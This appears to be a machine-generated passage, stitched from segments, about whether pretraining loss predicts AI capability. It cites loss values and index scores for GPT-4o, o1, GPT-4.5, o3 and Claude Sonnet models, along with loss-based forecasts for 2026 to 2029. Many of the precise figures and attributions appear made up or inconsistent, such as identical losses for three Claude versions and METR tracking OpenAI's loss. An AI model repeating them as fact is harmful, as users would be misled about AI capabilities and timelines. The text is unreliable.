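Kaplan objects to using loss as a common limit mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic saw the same with its own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

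Abilities and loss have started improving faster at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. In 2026 the loss fell much faster, but METR did not find an equally large acceleration in a general index of abilities, as 机器之心 reports.

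OpenAI accepts that loss doesn't capture reasoning, but argues that it is still the best early sign of entirely new abilities. Its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once it moved to one with a loss of about 0.76, though nobody had predicted it would happen at that loss. OpenAI expects more surprises at around 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks AI could bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027.

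A forecaster can extrapolate loss like a construction trend, but the result depends almost entirely on which part of the curve they extend. At METR's recent rate, OpenAI would go from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732 in November 2026 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the rate that held until February 2026, it would reach those levels in spring 2028 and spring 2029.
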